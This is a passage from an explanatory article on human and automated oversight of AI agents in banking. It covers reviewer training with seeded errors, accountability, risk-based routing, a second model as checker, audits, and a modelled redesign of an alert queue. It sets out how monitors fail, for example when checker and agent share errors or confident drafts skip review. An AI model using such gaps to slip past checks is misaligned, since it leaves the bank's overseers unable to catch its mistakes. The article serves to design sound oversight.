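A clinical review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends simulations in which doctors get deliberately wrong AI advice. It also recommends that doctors assess the patient first and look for evidence that contradicts the AI. The review does not report results for these measures.

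Seeing an AI make mistakes may not be enough to reduce over-trust without feedback or instruction. In *Augmentation or erosion*, the first ten suggestions shown to the radiologists described earlier were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Despite these errors, the least experienced radiologists did not learn to distrust the suggestions.

A bank could train reviewers on its agent's actual mistakes. In the garden centre case, a trainer would show the approved dismissal, let the reviewer look for the fault, then show the two years of deposits side by side. The lesson is to compare the number of deposits as well as the total, which a reviewer can also do on the next alert. This should suit Team B, whose members open the right records but don't know what to compare. Two hours of training a quarter would take about 0.5% of the reviewers' time.

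Reviewers can also use seeded errors for practice, like the short bursts of frequent targets in Wolfe's baggage experiments. A bank could have each reviewer spend ten minutes a day on drafts that are often wrong, which would take 100 of the team's 4,200 minutes. It should keep the practice scores out of its detection rate. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this with bank reviewers.

### One accountable approver

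Naming one person as responsible for an approval is meant to stop reviewers from relying on one another. Patrick Hall told American Banker that people are more likely to keep checking if they feel that the AI helps them do their own work and that they still make the critical decision. Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell Bank sees less danger in the agents than in managers who outsource judgements they are accountable for.

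The experiments described earlier partly support this, since holding people accountable reduced errors among students but had no significant effect on pilots. Huang and colleagues note that an organisation can require a responsible signatory as a matter of principle, but whether that person judges better is a separate question that needs evidence.

Accountability takes no extra time in itself, but it can make reviewers more defensive. In the earlier model, with errors in 1% of drafts, a reviewer who treats a miss as ten times worse than a needless rejection catches 44% of errors. If personal responsibility makes her treat it as 20 times worse, she catches 58%, but her needless rejections rise from 16 to 36 per 1,000 drafts. At 20 minutes each, those 20 extra rejections take almost seven hours per 1,000 drafts, in which she catches between one and two more errors.

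Accountability also can't make up for too little review time. The bank would do better to name both the reviewer and the manager who sets the reviewer's target, and to hold that manager accountable for the detection rate.

### Rotation and a second review

Leigh Coney, the consultant who suggested seeded errors to American Banker, also recommends rotating reviews among teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for verification errors and occasionally bringing in outside experts. He argues that outsiders lack the familiarity that breeds complacency. But they may also know too little about a customer, such as a garden centre, to notice when its April activity is unusual. Coney offers these measures as advice, not as the result of a trial.

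Rotating reviewers between tasks could help because a change of task may restore attention, as Mackworth's breaks did, and because a new reviewer hasn't spent months seeing the agent be right. But a reviewer who moves every week has less chance to learn which mistakes each agent makes.

A second review helps only if it is independent, so the second reviewer should start from the source records, as in the rechecks described earlier.

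Even then, a second person may be a poor use of time. Suppose a four-minute review catches 40% of errors and an eight-minute review catches 80%. Two people who spend four minutes each and miss errors independently catch 64% between them (1 − 0.6²), while one person who spends all eight minutes catches 80%. A second reviewer is more useful when more time would not help the first, for example because the first reviewer can't read the language of the contract.

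### Choosing which cases a person sees

If a bank can't give every case a proper review, it has to choose which cases get one. In his letter to The Business Times, Wei You Pan proposes choosing by customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. A suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may need a person to review it, while document assembly within tight permissions may not.

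The earlier formula for when to check can include these factors. The harm from a mistake becomes the value at stake, *V*, times the share the bank could not recover, 1 − *r*. With *p* again the chance of an error, *d* the chance of finding it and *c* the cost of the check, review is worthwhile when

*p* × *V* × (1 − *r*) × *d* > *c*

If a check finds 80% of errors, using it on a $50,000 payment to a new overseas supplier saves $720 on average, assuming a 2% chance of error and that 10% of the money could be recovered. Using it on a $200,000 transfer between two of the bank's own accounts saves only $3.20, assuming a 0.1% chance of error and that 98% could be recovered. If the check costs $6, the bank should review only the smaller payment, although a rule based on value alone would select only the larger one. Laundering alerts fit the formula less well, because the harm falls largely on the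 public and has no obvious price.

The weak point is *p*, which is easiest to take from the agent's own confidence. Reviewers would then get the drafts with low confidence scores. Suppose the agent reports low confidence in 200 of 1,000 drafts, and these include 4 of the 10 errors. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see will stop 3.2 on average, twice as many as if they had reviewed 200 drafts at random. But even perfect reviewers would miss the other six errors, because they would never see those drafts.

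Those six are also the kind of error human review most needs to find. The agent that confused Calder Trading Ltd with an older company found no sign of a mistake, because everything it found about the wrong company was consistent. The same mistake would make the other factors (value, reversibility and customer risk) wrong if the agent supplied them, so the bank should calculate them from its own records.

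Routing can also hide errors in the drafts that skip review. If reviewers see only doubtful drafts, they will find errors only in those drafts, and the bank's records will seem to confirm that the confident ones are safe. To test whether they are, reviewers also need a random sample of the drafts that routing would have let through.

### What McKinsey's 70% to 75% refers to

The cost of oversight is the main argument for selective review. The figure Pan quoted for this cost comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide to the economics of agents that cites model prices from July 2026.

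According to McKinsey, token costs (what a bank pays to use the AI model) "frequently" make up 20% to 25% of the variable costs of an agent doing a customer-service task in banking, and human oversight makes up 70% to 75%. These appear to be typical figures from the firm's experience, not measurements of one named agent. McKinsey does not explain how it calculated the shares or how many banks they cover. The shares also exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

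A large share of spending on oversight does not show that oversight is excessive, because the share also depends on other costs. If oversight costs $72, tokens $24 and other variable items $4, oversight makes up 72% of the total. If the price of tokens halves, that share rises to 82%, even though staff review no more cases than before. The share also doesn't measure what the reviewers caught.

For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review only 10% to 20% of an agent's runs. If McKinsey's cost shares also applied to onboarding, reviewing every run would cost a bank about five times as much in variable costs as reviewing 15% of them. In an illustrative account opening, McKinsey expects the full cost per customer to fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30. A bank that needs to review most files would lose much of that saving. It may still save money, but it should find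 out how many files need review before it estimates its savings.

### A second model as the checker

A second AI model can check every draft at little cost, without the lapses that boredom causes in people. Automated checking can far outperform people, as it did in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands.

How the bank asks the second model matters. Liu and Gao also tried to make their language models less trusting of false assurances about computer code, but prompt instructions were unreliable. The best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed when they repeated the test on new code.

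A separate verification step worked better. The model checked each note against the code in a separate request, then saw a list of the notes it had refuted before giving a verdict. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs of code samples. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. By analogy, a bank should have the checker test each statement in the agent's draft against the bank's records, one at a time, before asking for an overall opinion.

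A checker using that method would still approve the furniture importer's rationale, because every statement in it was true. The bank would have to give the checker a separate task, such as finding out who provided the money.

The two models may also make the same errors, because they learned from similar data, follow the same bank policy or read the same incomplete records. Suppose the agent makes 10 errors, and the checker would make the same mistake on six of them and catches 80% of the other four. It stops about three errors and misses about seven. A bank that assumed the models' errors were independent would have expected it to miss two. Using another vendor's model may reduce the overlap, but it won't help if both models start from the wrong company's register entry.

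When both models make the same error, the human reviewer may check the draft less carefully because "confirmed by a second model" sounds like independent evidence. It may be safer to show her only the disagreements and to keep checking a sample of the drafts on which the models agree.

The bank can catch some errors without a second model. Ordinary software can compare the registration number on Calder's application form with the one on the register extract. It costs almost nothing to run and doesn't share the agent's tendency to confuse similar names, but it finds only the mismatches that someone thought to define.

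### Automating with limits and a later audit

Sometimes review adds nothing that a bank can measure. Suppose an agent matches 500 small trade records a day and gets five wrong. Reviewers spend a minute on each record, more than eight hours a day in total, and catch none of 50 errors seeded to test them. Their true detection rate is probably below about 7%, so they stop at most one real error every three days.

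The bank should first find out why reviewers miss errors. If they catch errors when given three minutes per item, the time limit was the problem, and removing the reviewers would make the bank's own bad design permanent. If they still catch almost nothing, the bank can let the agent act alone where the law allows it and use the reviewers' time elsewhere.

The bank then has to rely on limits instead of the reviewer. Its software could cap the value of each match and the daily total, allow only entries that staff can reverse, and stop the agent when unusual results suddenly increase. These controls, like the hard limit that Citigroup's London desk lacked, work even if nobody reads a warning.

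An audit after the event finds errors that stay under the limits. If staff redo 20 matches a day from the source records, they should find about one error a week while the agent is wrong 1% of the time, and about five if its error rate rises to 5%. Audits work for mistakes that the bank can still correct a week later, but not for a payment to a fraudster, who will have moved the money by then.

An audit also helps only if the bank acts on the results. Bank of America failed for years to act on the results of its own tests.

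### An alert process before and after

The redesign below uses the earlier queue, in which ten reviewers with seven hours each handle 1,000 clearances a day. All the inputs, including the catch rates, are assumptions. In the old process, reviewers spend 4.2 minutes on every draft and catch 40% of errors. In the new one, they review fewer than half the drafts, spend eight minutes on each and catch 80% of the errors in those drafts.

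The bank's software chooses the cases for review. Fixed rules flag any draft where the number of deposits has changed sharply, registration numbers differ, an account remains unread, or a third party funded an overseas transfer. The bank's own records then identify other high-risk customers and payments. Reviewers also get a random 60 of the remaining 600 drafts. A second model checks the other 540. Assuming it flags 30% of the wrong drafts and 3% of the correct ones, it adds about 17 cases.

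| Group of drafts | Drafts | Errors in them | Reviewed | Minutes each | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** all | 1,000 (assumed) | 10 (assumed) | 1,000 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| **After:** flagged by fixed rules | 150 (assumed) | 4 (assumed) | 150 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| **After:** high risk in the bank's records | 250 (assumed) | 3 (assumed) | 250 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
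| **After:** all others | 600 | 3 | 77 | 8 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| **After:** total | 1,000 | 10 | 477 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Over 250 working days, misses fall from 1,500 to about 880 with the same staff. Reviews take about 3,820 minutes a day, which leaves each reviewer 38 minutes for breaks and practice. If we assume the longer check also raises *d′* from 2 to 3, needless rejections fall from about 12 a day to about 7. The table excludes what the bank must pay to build the rules and run the second model.

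In the 400 cases that the rules and records select, reviewers see the evidence and record a decision before they see the agent's recommendation. The table includes no benefit from this step because results from trials of cognitive forcing vary too much to support an estimate. The remaining 523 drafts go through without human review, and about two of them are wrong. One named executive has to approve letting these drafts through, because reviewers aren't responsible for cases they never saw.

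The gain depends mostly on how well the bank chooses which cases to review. The table assumes that 81% of the errors reach a reviewer. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, the new process is better than the old one only if more than half of all errors reach them. If the bank chose cases at random, it would miss 6.2 errors a day, slightly more than before. Reviewers might also catch fewer than 80%, even with the longer check. If only 60% of errors reached them and they caught 60% of those, the bank would miss 6.4 a day.

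A bank can test this before it commits. It could assign alerts at random to the old and new processes and plant about 60 errors in each, enough to have a good chance of detecting the difference between catching 40% of them and catching 65%. The errors must enter the queue before the software selects cases for review, or the test will leave out errors in the cases that reviewers never see. At three planted errors a day in each process, the trial would take 20 working days.
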